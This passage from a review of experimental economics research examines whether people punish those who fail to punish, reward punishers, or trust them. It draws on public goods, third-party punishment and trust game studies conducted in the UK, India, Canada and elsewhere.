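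A second round can therefore help even if no one ever punishes Ben for standing by. If Dev expects Ann to hit back, he has less reason to attack her. If he usually accepts her fines without hitting back, she can keep punishing him when he withholds. In the most successful treatment, each player earned 4 points more per period than in its reference treatment. About 2.6 of those points came from higher contributions and 1.4 from lower losses to punishment.

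Ann still ends up slightly behind Ben in such a group. First-round punishment in the most successful treatment cost 1.03 points per player per period, of which punishers paid only about a quarter. If one member of each group had done all the punishing, that person would have paid about 1 point per period out of average earnings of 29.5. The second-order free-rider problem remains, but it matters less when punishing costs so little.

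If players can only punish their own punishers in the second round, Ann has none of this protection. Dev can retaliate without the others finding out, and they cannot respond on her behalf. If Ann stops punishing as a result, Dev can go back to withholding, and conditional cooperators such as Ben and Cara may also contribute less.

Kamei and Putterman offer two explanations for why seeing everything might make revenge more selective. Players may hold back from unjustified revenge because they fear being punished for it, even if nobody ever is. They may also learn from the overall pattern that the group approves of punishing free riders and disapproves of punishing cooperators. Neither explanation has much direct support. In the treatment where players saw everything but had no display of the past, the regression did not show that they hit back more at antisocial punishers, and the simpler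 tests of selective revenge had too few cases to be conclusive.

The benefit did not appear in Tianjin either. One treatment there closely matched the most successful one at Brown: both had fixed labels, full information, a display of past behaviour and a second round open to everyone. Contributions were about the same as with a single round of punishment. When punished by someone who had contributed more, players in Tianjin retaliated 24% of the time, compared with 5.6% at Brown. This fits the idea that a second round helps only when people who punish free riders are safe from revenge, but it also means that full information does not reliably make them safe. In Rennes, where labels changed every period, players with full information and a second round contributed less than those with a single round. Each of these treatments had only six to ten groups, so some of the disagreement may be due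 to chance.

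## Bystanders who punish those who let an offence pass

The non-punishers in these group games were also victims of the offence. When Ben lets Dev off, he overlooks his own loss, whereas a third party who sees the same offence has lost nothing. People might blame this observer either more or less than Ben for failing to punish Dev, but we cannot tell which from games in which every player has a stake.

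Martin, Jordan and colleagues (2019), in *When do we punish people who don't?*, tested whether participants would punish observers and victims who had failed to punish an offender. Some of the experiments were games played for money. Others described hypothetical everyday situations, such as a boss who might lose her job because she did not discipline her employees. Across the studies, participants consistently punished observers who had let an offence pass. They punished victims less for doing the same, and sometimes not at all.

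The two methods' results agreed, which matters because each method has a different limitation. Punishing a character in a story costs participants nothing, so stories can show what people think a non-punisher deserves but not whether they would pay to impose it. Games show what people will pay, but in a setting unlike most of daily life.

Krügel and Maaser (2020) also studied how a fourth party, who is involved in neither the offence nor the response to it, treats a third party who has seen a norm violation. Kamei, Sharma and Walker (2025) report in *Collective Sanction Enforcement* that in this study, too, fourth parties punished third parties who failed to punish.

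### Why victims get off more lightly

People may think that a victim has the right to forgive. If Dev steals from Ben, Ben can let it go because the loss is his, whereas Cara, who only watched, would be letting it go on Ben's behalf. People may also dislike taking money from someone who has just lost some. Or they may apply pressure only where they think it is needed, since victims are often angry enough to punish without it.

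The repeated group games are a rough test of these ideas. A right to forgive should have protected Ben only partly, because Dev's decision also cost Ann and Cara 8 points each, and Ben cannot forgive that for them. Yet most players left people like him alone. The idea that people apply pressure where it is needed also fits poorly, since some members of these groups did let free riders off, so pressure was needed. Sympathy for someone who has already lost money fits the results more easily. Embarrassment does too, because Cara is in no position to blame Ben if she also left Dev alone, whereas an outsider judging a non-punisher has no such record to worry about.

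Whatever the reason, the difference between victims and observers makes the evidence less contradictory than it looks. Kiyonari and Barclay's participants, who seldom punished non-punishers, were also dealing with fellow players, whereas the clearest cases of second-order punishment come from experiments where the non-punisher was only an observer.

### An offence with three witnesses

Kamei, Sharma and Walker studied what happens when several third parties see the same offence. Each can leave the punishing to the others, which brings back the second-order free-rider problem among people with no stake in the original game. They ran the experiment with 254 people at Newcastle University in the UK and 262 at Ashoka University in Sonipat, India.

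Two players in each group played a prisoner's dilemma, which works like a public goods game for two. Each had 40 points and decided whether to send 16 of them to the other, and the experimenter tripled any points sent. If both sent their points, each ended with 72. If neither did, each kept 40. If only one did, that player ended with 24 and the other with 88. Keeping the 16 points therefore left a player 16 points better off than sending them, whatever the other player did. Below, "betrayer" means a player who kept the points while the other sent them.

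Each third party had 60 points and could spend up to 10 on punishing each player. Each point spent took 3 from the target. Some groups had one third party and others had three. In a third set of groups, there were three third parties and a second stage, where each saw how the other two had treated the players and could punish those two at the same rate. The experiment had 18 to 23 groups of each kind in each country. Everyone played once and anonymously, so a third party who punished a lenient colleague could not expect to benefit if that colleague became stricter.

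Many still did so. The table shows how often, when two third parties treated a player differently, one of them then paid to punish the other.

| What the punished third party had done | UK | India |
|---|---|---|
| Punished a betrayer less than the colleague had | 55% | 61% |
| Punished a defector less, when both players had defected | 47% | 45% |
| Punished a cooperator more, when both players had cooperated | 48% | 26% |
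| Punished a cooperator more, when the other player had defected | 45% | 30% |

The percentages for betrayal are the strongest published evidence in this debate that people will pay to punish non-punishers, but they also include punishment of people who did punish, only less. A third party counted as lenient if they spent less on punishing the betrayer than the colleague judging them did, so someone who spent 4 points would be lenient relative to a colleague who spent 6. In both countries, third parties punished lenient colleagues significantly more often than they punished colleagues who had been at least as harsh as themselves. When both players had defected, the difference was significant only in the UK.

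The percentages also come from fewer people than cases. The UK figure for betrayal is 132 cases out of 238, but only 57 people made those decisions. Kamei and colleagues allowed for this in their regressions.

### Enforcing a norm or evening out the earnings

Third parties who punish lenient colleagues may care about the norm, or they may only want to avoid ending up behind others. Suppose Ann and Ben each start with 60 points. Ann spends 6 on punishing a betrayer and Ben spends nothing, which leaves her 6 points behind him. If she then spends 2 points to fine Ben 6, she has 52 and he has 54, so the gap shrinks to 2.

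A dislike of unequal earnings would also explain why third parties punish betrayers. A third party with 60 points is 28 behind a betrayer with 88, and each point she spends on punishment closes that gap by 2. Kamei and colleagues analysed this with Fehr and Schmidt's standard model, in which *α* is how much a person minds having less than others and *β* is how much she minds having more. In the model, a single third party will punish a betrayer if *α* + *β*/2 is greater than 1. When there are three, each will punish only if *α*/2 + 3*β*/4 is greater than 1, which is harder to satisfy for someone who mostly minds being behind. If all three punish equally, they have no reason in this model to fine each other.

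The UK results on cooperators count against this explanation. If Ben has spent points on punishing a cooperator and Ann has not, Ben is already behind her, and fining him widens the gap. Third parties in the UK fined the harsher colleague in 45% to 48% of cases, significantly more often than they fined colleagues who had not been harsher to the cooperator. They seem to have had a view about which punishment was right and to have spent points enforcing it, whether a colleague had been too lenient or too harsh.

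In India, third parties fined colleagues for harshness towards cooperators in only 26% to 30% of cases, not significantly more often than they fined other colleagues. They were most likely to fine a colleague who had saved money by sparing a betrayer. A wish to even out earnings could explain this, so the 61% from India, though higher, is weaker evidence of a metanorm than the 55% from the UK.

### How the witnesses' punishment changed

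Second-order punishment matters for cooperation only if it makes people punish offenders more. In the UK, third parties who were the only witness punished a betrayer 83% of the time and spent 4.1 points on average. With three witnesses and no second-order punishment, the average fell to about 2.4 points each, estimated from betrayers' losses. It was about 3.3 when second-order punishment was possible.

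The fines look large enough to produce such an effect. Third parties had to fine in steps of 2 points, and each step took 6 points from the target. A third party who was more lenient towards a betrayer than one colleague lost at least 3.3 points (55% of 6) to that colleague on average. Ignoring the betrayer saved about the same amount. If both colleagues were harsher, a lenient third party lost at least twice what they saved. The net incentive was smaller, because third parties sometimes fined colleagues who had been as harsh as they were.

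Kamei and colleagues conclude that the second stage counteracted free riding among the witnesses, but their evidence is indirect. They compared each kind of three-witness group with the one-witness groups. Punishment per witness was significantly lower in the three-witness groups without the second stage, and not significantly lower in those with it. This does not establish that the two kinds of three-witness group differ from each other. A rough test using betrayers' average earnings and their standard errors suggests that a gap this large would arise about one time in eight if the second stage had no effect. The difference is in the direction one would expect from Axelrod's metanorm, but 18 groups of one kind and 19 of the other are too few to be sure of it.

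They favour conformity as the explanation for the UK results. In their model, a third party spends *p* points on punishing an offender when others spend *m* on average, and her utility is −*p* − *φ*(*p* − *m*)², where *φ* measures how much she minds departing from what others do. She does best by spending *m* − 1/(2*φ*), so her spending rises and falls with theirs but is always a little lower.

If everyone reasons like this, average punishment should fall as people adjust to each other, until nobody punishes. This kind of conformity cannot sustain punishment alone, but a limited fine for leniency is enough to stop the decline, provided that a third party loses more than one point in fines for each point she saves by being lenient.

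### Why cooperation came to pay in the UK but not in India

The next table gives the players' average earnings after the third parties' fines. The first two columns show whether cooperating or defecting earns more against a cooperator, and the last two show the same against a defector.

| Third parties | Both cooperate | Defects on a cooperator | Cooperates with a defector | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
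| None | 72.0 | 88.0 | 24.0 | 40.0 |
| UK, one | 70.4 | 76.3 | 21.4 | 35.0 |
| UK, three | 68.0 | 66.0 | 17.7 | 29.3 |
| UK, three with a second stage | 64.4 | 58.0 | 17.1 | 26.4 |
| India, one | 72.0 | 84.2 | 23.1 | 38.7 |
| India, three | 66.9 | 67.7 | 17.7 | 24.9 |
| India, three with a second stage | 63.9 | 71.5 | 17.7 | 28.9 |

A player who betrays a cooperator gains 16 points before any punishment. To cancel that gain, fines must take 16 points more from betrayers than from players who cooperate with each other. In the UK, this difference was about 10 points with one third party, 18 with three, and 22 with three and a second stage. Only with the second stage was cooperating with a cooperator significantly more profitable than betraying one. With three third parties and no second stage, the two choices earned about the same.

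Mutual cooperation was then an equilibrium, meaning that neither player could earn more by changing only his own choice. Mutual defection remained an equilibrium too, because cooperating with a defector still paid less than defecting. On the UK figures, cooperation paid if a player thought the other was at least 59% likely to cooperate. In those groups, 63% of players cooperated, barely above that threshold.

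In India, the difference in fines was about 4 points with one third party, 15 with three, and 8 with three and a second stage. A single Indian third party punished a betrayer 37% of the time and spent 1.1 points on average, about a quarter of the UK amount. Unlike in the UK, adding third parties did not make each one punish less, but much of the extra punishment went to the wrong people. No single third party had punished players who cooperated with each other. With three and a second stage, 23% did, and those players lost about 8 points each. The other third parties did little to discourage this. Fining lenient third parties raises the total amount of punishment, but defectors have a reason to change only if cooperators are mostly spared.

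In the UK, the difference in fines grew by 12 points. About 8 of those points came from having three witnesses instead of one, and the other 4 came from the second stage. Fehr and Fischbacher, who introduced the third-party punishment game in 2004, had already concluded that it would take more than one third party to make a violation unprofitable.

The better incentives did not lead to more cooperation. In the UK, 67% of players cooperated with one third party watching, 81% with three, and 63% with three plus a second stage, but none of these differences was significant. In India the rates were 47%, 55% and 58%. The players decided only once, before they saw any punishment, so they could not learn from experience that betrayal no longer left them better off. It is unclear whether they would have learned this over repeated rounds. Even then, the second stage has a drawback that is not reflected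 in the incentives, because UK players who both cooperated earned 64.4 points when it was available and 68.0 when it was not.

Kamei and colleagues chose the UK and India because Enke argues that societies with historically tight kinship ties rely less on punishment by third parties. On his index of kinship tightness, which runs from 0 to 1, the UK scores 0.02 and India 0.78. As the theory predicts, a survey after the experiment found that the Indian participants were less willing than the UK participants to punish someone who had treated others unfairly, relative to their willingness to take revenge for themselves. But the experiment compared only one university in each country, and Ashoka, the Indian one, charges more than fifty times the fees of the University of Delhi. Many other differences between the two groups could explain the results. Attitudes and beliefs also predicted punishment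 in some treatments and not in others, without an obvious pattern, and Kamei and colleagues acknowledge that the specific causes are unclear.

### Answering for situations that never happen

Researchers often collect this kind of data with the strategy method, in which they ask each third party in advance how much to punish in every possible situation, then carry out the answer for the situation that occurs. In Kamei, Sharma and Walker's experiment, third parties first decided what to do in each of four cases, in which a cooperator or a defector was matched with a cooperator or a defector. In the second stage they went through 30 scenarios showing what had happened in the game and how their two colleagues had responded. A computer had made up 28 or 29 of these, and participants did not know which one or two were real until they had answered them all.

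Without this method the experiment would have yielded very little data, because a third party can spare a betrayer only if there is one, and most players in the UK cooperated. However, people may respond more calmly, or more severely, to a hypothetical question than to a real event. Seeing thirty similar screens in a row may also lead them to apply a rule they would not otherwise have thought of.

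Kamei and colleagues cite Jordan and colleagues (2016), who found that third parties' punishment of offenders does not depend on whether researchers use the strategy method. That is reassuring about the first stage, but in the second stage participants judge punishers and face far more scenarios. For that stage, Kamei and colleagues repeated their analysis using only scenarios that had occurred in at least one group. The main results held, with third parties in both countries still fining lenient colleagues and those in the UK still fining colleagues who had been harsh to cooperators. Strange, computer-generated situations therefore cannot explain the findings, although participants were still answering a long series of questions about punishment.

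### Does the task itself invite punishment?

A more serious objection, with or without the strategy method, is that a third party in these games has little to do except punish. A participant who receives 60 points and detailed instructions for reducing other people's earnings may conclude that the experimenter expects her to do so. She may also want to appear to care about fairness.

Pedersen, McAuliffe and McCullough (2018) ran five experiments in which a stranger insulted someone, and measured aggression towards the stranger in a way designed to minimise this pressure to punish. Participants who were insulted became angry and punished the stranger. Those who saw a friend insulted did so too, but to a lesser degree. Those who saw another stranger insulted became somewhat angry but did not punish, except in one experiment.

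These results contrast sharply with the standard game, in which third parties often spend real money to punish anonymously on behalf of other people, according to Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2016). People may disagree more about whether an insult calls for a response than about whether a loss of money does. But if witnesses rarely punish on behalf of strangers outside such games, the high rates in Newcastle exaggerate how much enforcement there is for a metanorm to support.

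One result from Kamei and colleagues' experiment also suggests that the task encouraged punishment. In the UK groups with a second stage, 28% of third parties spent points on punishing players who had both cooperated and had apparently done nothing wrong. Participants may have been confused or spiteful, or may have used the option because it was there. Whatever the reason, it could also explain some of the fines on lenient colleagues.

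However, an invitation to punish would not by itself explain whom people chose to punish. If participants were only looking for something to do with their points, they should have fined harsh and lenient colleagues alike. Likewise, Martin and colleagues' participants punished non-punishing victims less than non-punishing observers, although they had the same opportunity to punish both. The objection therefore holds only if participants guessed which targets the experimenter had in mind, or which ones a decent person would choose. They would then be following a shared idea of who deserves punishment, even if only for the sake of appearances.

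A concern for appearances may be enough to solve the second-order free-rider problem. If Cara fines Ben only to show others that she takes offences seriously, Ben loses the same number of points and has the same reason to punish Dev next time. But someone who punishes to impress others will stop when nobody is looking, and Kamei and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which third parties punished more when others could observe them. Pedersen and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their one exception. Participants who punished on behalf of a stranger may have wanted to avoid the disapproval of other bystanders, which would be an effect of a metanorm.

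Psychologists have not settled why third parties punish. *Children’s Third-Party Punishment Reveals a Genuine Concern for Fairness and Justice* (2026) describes a long debate over whether they act from strategic self-interest or moral commitment, and its title points to the second.

People also punish outside the laboratory, where no experimenter gives them the means to do so. Kamei and colleagues cite several places where people enforced rules without a state, including medieval Iceland, California during the gold rush, and the eleventh-century trading networks of the Maghribi merchants. They also cite Mathew and Boyd (2011), who studied warfare among nomadic herders in East Africa, where informal punishment took the place of formal institutions. These cases make it hard to argue that people punish on behalf of a group only because an experiment prompts them to. But a community can punish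 deserters or cheats without punishing those who don't take part in the punishment. To find second-order punishment in the field, researchers have to follow the people who refused to join in and record whether they lost help, trade or standing as a result.

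## Whether people pay those who punish

Groups can also encourage punishment by paying the people who do it. In the opening example, a reward of 4 points would make up for what Ann spent on fining Dev. But some people also give money to players who have not punished anyone. If Ben would give Ann 3 points for leaving Dev alone and 5 for fining him, fining Dev earns her only 2 extra points. Rewards cover the cost of punishing only if punishers receive more than non-punishers by at least that cost.

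### Rewards from bystanders

*Third-party punishers are rewarded, but third-party helpers even more so* (Raihani and Bshary, 2015) used the dictator game, in which an allocator divides money between himself and a recipient who has no say. A third party saw the division and could do nothing or, depending on the treatment, punish the allocator, help the recipient, or choose between the two. A bystander then saw the third party's response and could reward her. Bystanders rewarded third parties who had punished a selfish allocator more often than those who had done nothing, and they rewarded helpers even more.

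Kiyonari and Barclay's participants may have withheld rewards from punishers because they objected to the harm or because they suspected the punishers' motives. Raihani and Bshary's result favours the second explanation, although the two sets of experiments differ in other ways. A third party in the dictator game has lost nothing, so revenge is a much less likely motive for punishing. Bystanders were willing to pay these punishers, but they should have withheld rewards if they objected to harm whoever caused it. The preference for helpers fits both explanations, because a helper harms nobody and cannot be acting out of envy of the allocator.

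Raihani and Bshary point out that future partners may also cooperate with a punisher because they fear her, whereas bystanders may help her because they think she acted justly. In a helping game where players knew who had punished non-cooperators, punishers received help more often, and the extra help fully covered what they had spent on punishing. This advantage disappeared when players no longer knew who had punished.

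### Rewards from people who depend on the punisher

A bystander who never meets the punisher again gains nothing by paying her. Members of a lasting group may have more reason to pay, and Horne (2007) argues in *Explaining Norm Enforcement* that this depends on how much they need each other. In her experiments, a computer-simulated thief stole from group members, and each victim decided whether to pay to punish the thief. Members could also give each other points, and Horne measured support for punishing by how many more points they gave to victims who had punished than to victims who had let the theft go.

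A related experiment varied how much group members depended on each other by making a point received from another player worth either one or three of a player's own points. Members who depended on each other gave punishers larger extra rewards, and groups that gave larger rewards also punished more.

Horne argues that people support a punisher to keep her as a partner. If Ann pays to punish the thief, and Ben then gives her nothing while Cara is generous, Ann may prefer to deal with Cara in future. Ben loses little if he does just as well alone, but a lot if he relies on what Ann gives him.

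Dependence can also make it easier to reimburse a punisher. If Ann has spent 4 points on punishing, Ben and Cara must each give her 2 extra points to make up for it when gifts keep their value, but only two-thirds of a point each when gifts triple in value.

Rewards also rose when punishing became more expensive. This means that members took the cost into account, though the rewards may not have covered all of it. Members who were highly dependent on each other even rewarded punishment that cost the group more than it saved.

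The benefits of enforcement still somewhat influenced what people rewarded. Horne (2004), in *Collective Benefits, Exchange Interests, and Norm Enforcement*, found that group members enforced norms and metanorms more when enforcement made it easier for them to trade profitably with each other.

An outside authority can weaken this support. In an earlier experiment, Horne let group members use a tax-funded agent, which represented a legal system and reduced the personal cost of punishing. As people used it more, they received less support from the others for punishing, and members came to value their relationships less. Lowering the personal cost of punishing may therefore reduce punishers' disadvantage but also leave fewer people willing to compensate them for it.

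### Paying a leader to punish

In *Solving the second-order free rider problem in a public goods game*, Ozono, Jin and colleagues (2016) gave one randomly chosen member of each group, the leader, the job of punishing and let the five followers decide whether to fund the punishment. The 270 participants, all university students, played for 15 periods in groups of six.

In each period, every follower chose whether to put 100 tokens into a common fund. Each contribution gave each of the five followers 40 tokens, so a follower who did not contribute was 60 tokens better off. In 27 of the 45 groups, each follower then chose whether to give the leader 20 tokens. After that, the leader learned who had contributed and who had supported her. She could spend the tokens they gave her, along with 20 of her own, on punishing followers. Every 20 tokens she spent took 40 from a follower, and she kept whatever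 she did not spend.

Leaders in the other 18 groups received 120 tokens per period from the experimenter, the most a leader could have had with everyone's support. They could easily afford to punish but could not gain support by it, and they punished non-contributors significantly less. So leaders seem to have punished partly to earn support. The prospect of support did not raise average contributions significantly, but contributions averaged more than 80% of the maximum in 8 of the 27 groups where support was possible, and in none of the 18 where it was not.

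Suppose four followers contribute and support the leader, while Dev does neither. He gains 80 tokens, 60 from withholding his contribution and 20 from withholding his support. If the leader spends 60 of her 100 available tokens on punishing him, he loses 120, which is 40 more than he gained. If he supports her from then on, she recovers the 60 tokens in three periods.

The leader, however, gains nothing from Dev's contributions to the common fund, because only followers share it. She has a direct interest in punishing people who do not pay her, but she profits from punishing free riders only if the followers respond with more support.

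Most followers did not respond that way to leaders who punished only free riders. Ozono and colleagues sorted the leaders by whom they had punished:

| Whom the leader punished | Leaders | Leader's average earnings minus followers' |
|---|---|---|
| Non-contributors and non-supporters | 10 | 5.2 tokens |
| Only non-supporters | 5 | 42.8 tokens |
| Only non-contributors | 7 | 18.8 tokens |

(Three of the remaining leaders punished only followers who had neither contributed nor given support, and two punished followers who had done both.)

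The seven leaders who punished only non-contributors received significantly less support and earned significantly less than the ten who also punished non-supporters. These seven most resemble Ann, because they punished on the group's behalf without forcing anyone to pay them. Their followers mostly left the funding to others, as Ben and Cara left the punishing to Ann.

The ten leaders who punished both kinds of free rider had the most support and the highest contributions, and their followers earned the most. But these leaders did not earn significantly more than those who punished only non-supporters, so a leader who cared only about money had no clear reason to protect the common fund. Followers who supported a leader of either kind may have been paying to avoid her fines. Ozono and colleagues warn that the system could produce tyranny.

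Leaders of all three kinds ended up with more than their followers on average, so punishing did not leave them at Ann's disadvantage. They also could not lose much, because a leader without any support had only her own 20 tokens to spend on punishing. But this does not show that punishing paid for itself, because a leader kept any support she did not spend. Punishing free riders paid only if it later brought in more support than it cost. The seven leaders who punished only free riders received little support, which makes that doubtful in their case.

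The comparison between kinds of leader also leaves the direction of cause unclear. Ozono and colleagues did not assign leaders to a way of punishing, and a leader with more support could punish more people. Wide punishment may have made followers more generous, but generous followers may also have enabled leaders to punish widely.

### When punishing makes a profit

*Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* describes a series of dictator games in which some punishers earned a bonus for taking money from allocators. These bonuses destabilized cooperation. Given the choice, people still played with paid punishers, even though this reduced their own earnings.

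People seem to have misjudged what the bonus would do. In one experiment, 286 people who had not played the game read how it worked. Of these, 89% expected a bonus to make the punisher more likely to take money from allocators, and 63% expected recipients to end up with more.

One possible reason for the damage is that a bonus for taking money gives the punisher a motive to take it from fair allocators too. An allocator who expects to lose money whether or not he shares has no reason to share. Bystanders who see whom the punisher targeted can avoid this problem by rewarding her only when the target behaved badly. A bonus also makes her motive harder to trust, because onlookers cannot tell whether she punished to uphold the rule or to earn the bonus.

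Rewards for punishers therefore need an upper limit as well as a lower one. If Ann gets back the 4 points she spent, she is no worse off than Ben, and she has no financial reason to look for more people to punish. If she gets 6, she gains 2 points each time she punishes someone, even if nobody has broken a rule.

### Who gives rewards

Ohtsubo, Sasaki and colleagues (2018), in *Within-individual associations among third-party intervention strategies*, studied whether people who reward others also punish. Participants could reward generous allocators, not punishers, so the experiment provides only indirect evidence about who would pay a punisher like Ann.

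Eighty-seven students saw the results of several dictator games. For each game, a student had 100 yen and could spend some of it to raise or lower either player's earnings by twice the amount spent. When an allocator had been generous, 62% of the students rewarded him. When an allocator had been unfair, 55% helped the recipient and 29% punished the allocator.

Students who helped victims were also much more likely to reward generous allocators, with a correlation of 0.72. The correlation between punishing and rewarding was only 0.18 and not significant. Students who gave rewards tended to feel sympathy and warmth for the recipient, while those who punished tended to feel anger at the unfair allocator and less sympathy for him. If the same pattern held for rewarding punishers, Ann would depend on people who give out of sympathy, and who might see her as harsh.

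But other features of the experiment could explain much of the link between helping and rewarding. A generous allocator had given away more than half of his money, so he was the poorer player in his pair, as was the victim of an unfair allocator. Someone who likes to help the poorer player would have paid both of them, and might also compensate Ann for the 4 points she lost. About a quarter of the students also gave money to players after a fair division, perhaps because some people like to give when the recipient gets two yen for each yen they spend.

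The weak correlation between punishing and rewarding is also uncertain, because with only 87 students the true value could be anywhere from about zero to almost 0.4. An earlier experiment by Almenberg and colleagues, which Ohtsubo and colleagues cite, suggests a stronger link. Of its participants, 36% both punished greedy allocators and rewarded generous ones, 9% only punished, and 20% only rewarded. So 80% of punishers also gave rewards, compared with 36% of non-punishers. Punishers may therefore be among the people most willing to pay other punishers, but neither experiment tested this directly.

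### Rewards that depend on the audience

Punishers can also gain status in their group. Hönig, Rau and colleagues (2025), in a study later published as *Receiving applause "from the right"* (2026), had 667 people play a repeated public goods game with punishment in small groups. As they had predicted, punishers gained more status among peers who scored high in right-wing authoritarianism, a tendency to defer to established authority, value convention and favour harsh treatment of people who violate it.

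Ann could therefore gain a good deal of status in one group and little in another by fining the same free rider. The finding is only a difference between audiences, so it does not mean that people who score low on authoritarianism look down on punishers. It also does not mean that people who admire punishers would pay them. A player who thinks highly of Ann can still leave it to Cara to reimburse Ann's 4 points.

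The punisher's character may also matter. In *When and why do narcissistic individuals attain social status?*, Grosz, Thielmann and colleagues ran a similar game with 644 people in groups of seven to nine. They measured narcissistic rivalry, the hostile side of narcissism, in which people protect their self-image by putting others down. This trait had a more positive relationship with status when participants could punish free riders than when they could share their resources. If punishing helps hostile people gain status, onlookers have some reason to question a punisher's motives.

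### Why some experiments found no reward

The experiments differ in who could reward the punisher, what position the punisher held and what form the reward took:

| Experiment | Who could reward the punisher | Who punished | Form of reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiyonari and Barclay | Fellow players | Fellow players | Money or approval | Punishers did no better than non-punishers |
| Raihani and Bshary | An uninvolved bystander | A third party | Material reward | Punishers did better, and helpers better still |
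| Horne | Members of the same group | The victim of a theft | Points | Punishers did better when members depended on each other |
| Ozono and colleagues | Followers | An appointed leader | Tokens | Leaders who punished only free riders received little |
| Hönig and colleagues | Fellow players | Fellow players | Status | Punishers gained more among authoritarian peers |

Kiyonari and Barclay's participants did not favour punishers with either money or approval, whereas Raihani and Bshary's bystanders rewarded them. The difference between money and approval therefore does not explain the disagreement.

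Belonging to the injured group does not by itself explain whether people pay punishers. Fellow players benefit when somebody punishes a free rider, which gives them more reason than a bystander to reward the punisher. But they have also lost money to the free rider and may not want to fall further behind by paying. A bystander has no such loss. Horne's participants belonged to the punisher's group, though, and they paid when they had a valuable relationship to protect. The prospect of future dealings with the punisher seems to matter more than membership.

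Punishers probably also receive less when onlookers can compare them with people who chose a kinder response. Kiyonari and Barclay's participants could support people who rewarded cooperators instead of supporting punishers. In Horne's experiments, a victim could only punish the thief or let the theft go, so members had no helper to prefer. But a kinder alternative does not always eliminate the reward for punishing, since Raihani and Bshary found that participants rewarded both punishers and helpers.

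In Ozono and colleagues' experiment, leaders who punished only free riders got little protection from suspicion by being appointed, even though punishing was their job. In an earlier experiment by Baldassarri and Grossman, leaders could sustain high cooperation without any support payments from followers. Some participants in that experiment knew each other, and Ozono and colleagues suggest that the leaders punished with their future reputation in mind. A punisher who will meet the same people again may care more about how they treat her afterwards than about an immediate payment.

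## Whether people trust punishers and choose them as partners

Ben can benefit Ann without setting out to reward her, by dealing with her for his own gain. If fining Dev makes Ann seem fair, people who want a fair partner may choose her, and what she gains from dealing with them may cover the 4 points she spent. Barclay (2006), in *Reputational benefits for altruistic punishment*, points out that this avoids the second-order free-rider problem. Ben would rather let Cara pay to reward Ann, but he wants a reliable partner for his own sake.

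The preference for punishers can last only if they are more reliable than other people, because otherwise people gain nothing by seeking them out.

### The trust game

Most of the experiments measure trust with the trust game, which has two players, a truster and a responder. In Barclay's version, each player starts with 10 lab dollars. The truster can send any part of their 10 to the responder, the experimenter triples the amount sent, and the responder decides how much of the tripled amount to return.

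If Ben sends Ann 8 dollars, he keeps 2 and she has 34. If she returns half of the 24 she received, he ends with 14 and she ends with 22, so both have gained. If she returns nothing, he is left with 2. Ben profits from sending money only if Ann returns more than a third of the tripled amount. The amount he sends measures how much he trusts her, and the share she returns measures how trustworthy she is.

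Ann gains from additional trust even if she repays it fairly. Each extra point Ben sends her becomes 3, and if she returns half, she keeps 1.5. To recover the 4 points she spent punishing Dev, she would need people to send her about 2⅔ points more in total than they would have if she had left him alone.

### One round of free riding or five

Barclay ran four studies with students at McMaster University in Canada. In one, 22 students each played a single round of a public goods game with three computer programs that they believed were other students. One program contributed almost nothing, one contributed 7 dollars and spent 2 on punishing the free rider, and one contributed 7 and punished nobody. The students then decided how much to entrust to each. They trusted the free rider least and, on average, did not distinguish between the punisher and the non-punisher. Fifteen of the 22 sent both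 the same amount.

Another 27 students played five rounds with similar programs. The punisher and the non-punisher contributed the same total, and the free rider began to contribute more after several fines. This time the students trusted the punisher more, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.048). Sixteen of them treated the two alike, and 9 of the other 11 sent more to the punisher. Barclay reports a 3.3% chance of at least 9 of the 11 favouring the punisher if students had no real preference. The chance of a split at least that uneven in either direction is 6.5%. The preference came from students who had punished a lot themselves, while those who had punished little trusted both players equally.

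Sixty more students played in groups without any programs, so Barclay could compare justified and unjustified punishment. He called punishment justified if its target was the lowest contributor in the group and had contributed less than the punisher. Players put more trust in people who had handed out more justified punishment, and less in people who had handed out more unjustified punishment. Justified punishers earned about as much as non-punishers in the same group, so the extra trust may have made up for what they had spent on punishing. The evidence is slightly weaker (p = 0.058) without the lowest contributor in each group, who could never count as a justified punisher.

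Barclay suggests that one round is too short for people to know whether a free rider deserves punishment or to see that punishing him works. After the five-round game, many students remarked that the free rider had contributed only after he was punished. One-round games that Barclay had run with Kiyonari did not increase trust in punishers either. So knowing each other only briefly may also help explain why Kiyonari and Barclay's participants approved of punishers no more than of non-punishers.

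In the remaining study, 52 students rated hypothetical punishers as more trustworthy, more concerned for the group and more worthy of respect than non-punishers, but not as nicer. Students also did not treat punishers more generously when they had nothing to gain from it. In the five-round study, Barclay told each student that one of the other players had sent them 8 dollars, which became 24. On average, students returned 10.3 dollars to the punisher and 12.9 to the non-punisher. Only eight students faced each, so the difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that students rewarded punishing. In a one-round study in Barclay's doctoral thesis, *Reputational Benefits of Altruism and Altruistic Punishment* (2005), students could give money to the other players, and punishers again received no more than non-punishers.

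Barclay found almost no punishment of non-punishers. Over five rounds, students spent an average of 0.3 dollars fining the non-punishing program and 0.2 dollars fining the punishing one. In the groups without programs, none of the 113 acts of punishment was clearly aimed at someone for failing to punish.

These studies do not show that punishers deserved the trust. The students who punished more did not return more money, although the samples were too small to rule out a moderate difference.

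### When punishing is the only way to make a good impression

Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness*, tested the same question online with 1,199 pairs, each made up of a signaller and a chooser. The signaller first played with strangers. Some signallers were third parties who could pay to punish a person who had refused to share money. Others could share money themselves, and a third group played both roles, with different strangers each time. The chooser then played a trust game with the signaller and could base the amount they sent on what the signaller had done. The last two columns below give differences in percentage points.

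| What signallers could do | What they did | Share who did it | Extra trust they received | Extra they returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punish only | Punished | 41% | 16 | 8 |
| Punish and help | Punished | 30% | 4 | −0.3 |
| Punish and help | Helped | 82% | 37 | 22 |
| Help only | Helped | 81% | 39 | 25 |

When signallers could only punish or do nothing, choosers trusted punishers considerably more than non-punishers, and punishers justified that trust by returning more. When signallers could also help, choosers trusted punishers only slightly more, after adjusting for whether the signallers had helped, and punishers returned no more than anyone else. The option to punish did not reduce trust in helpers in the same way.

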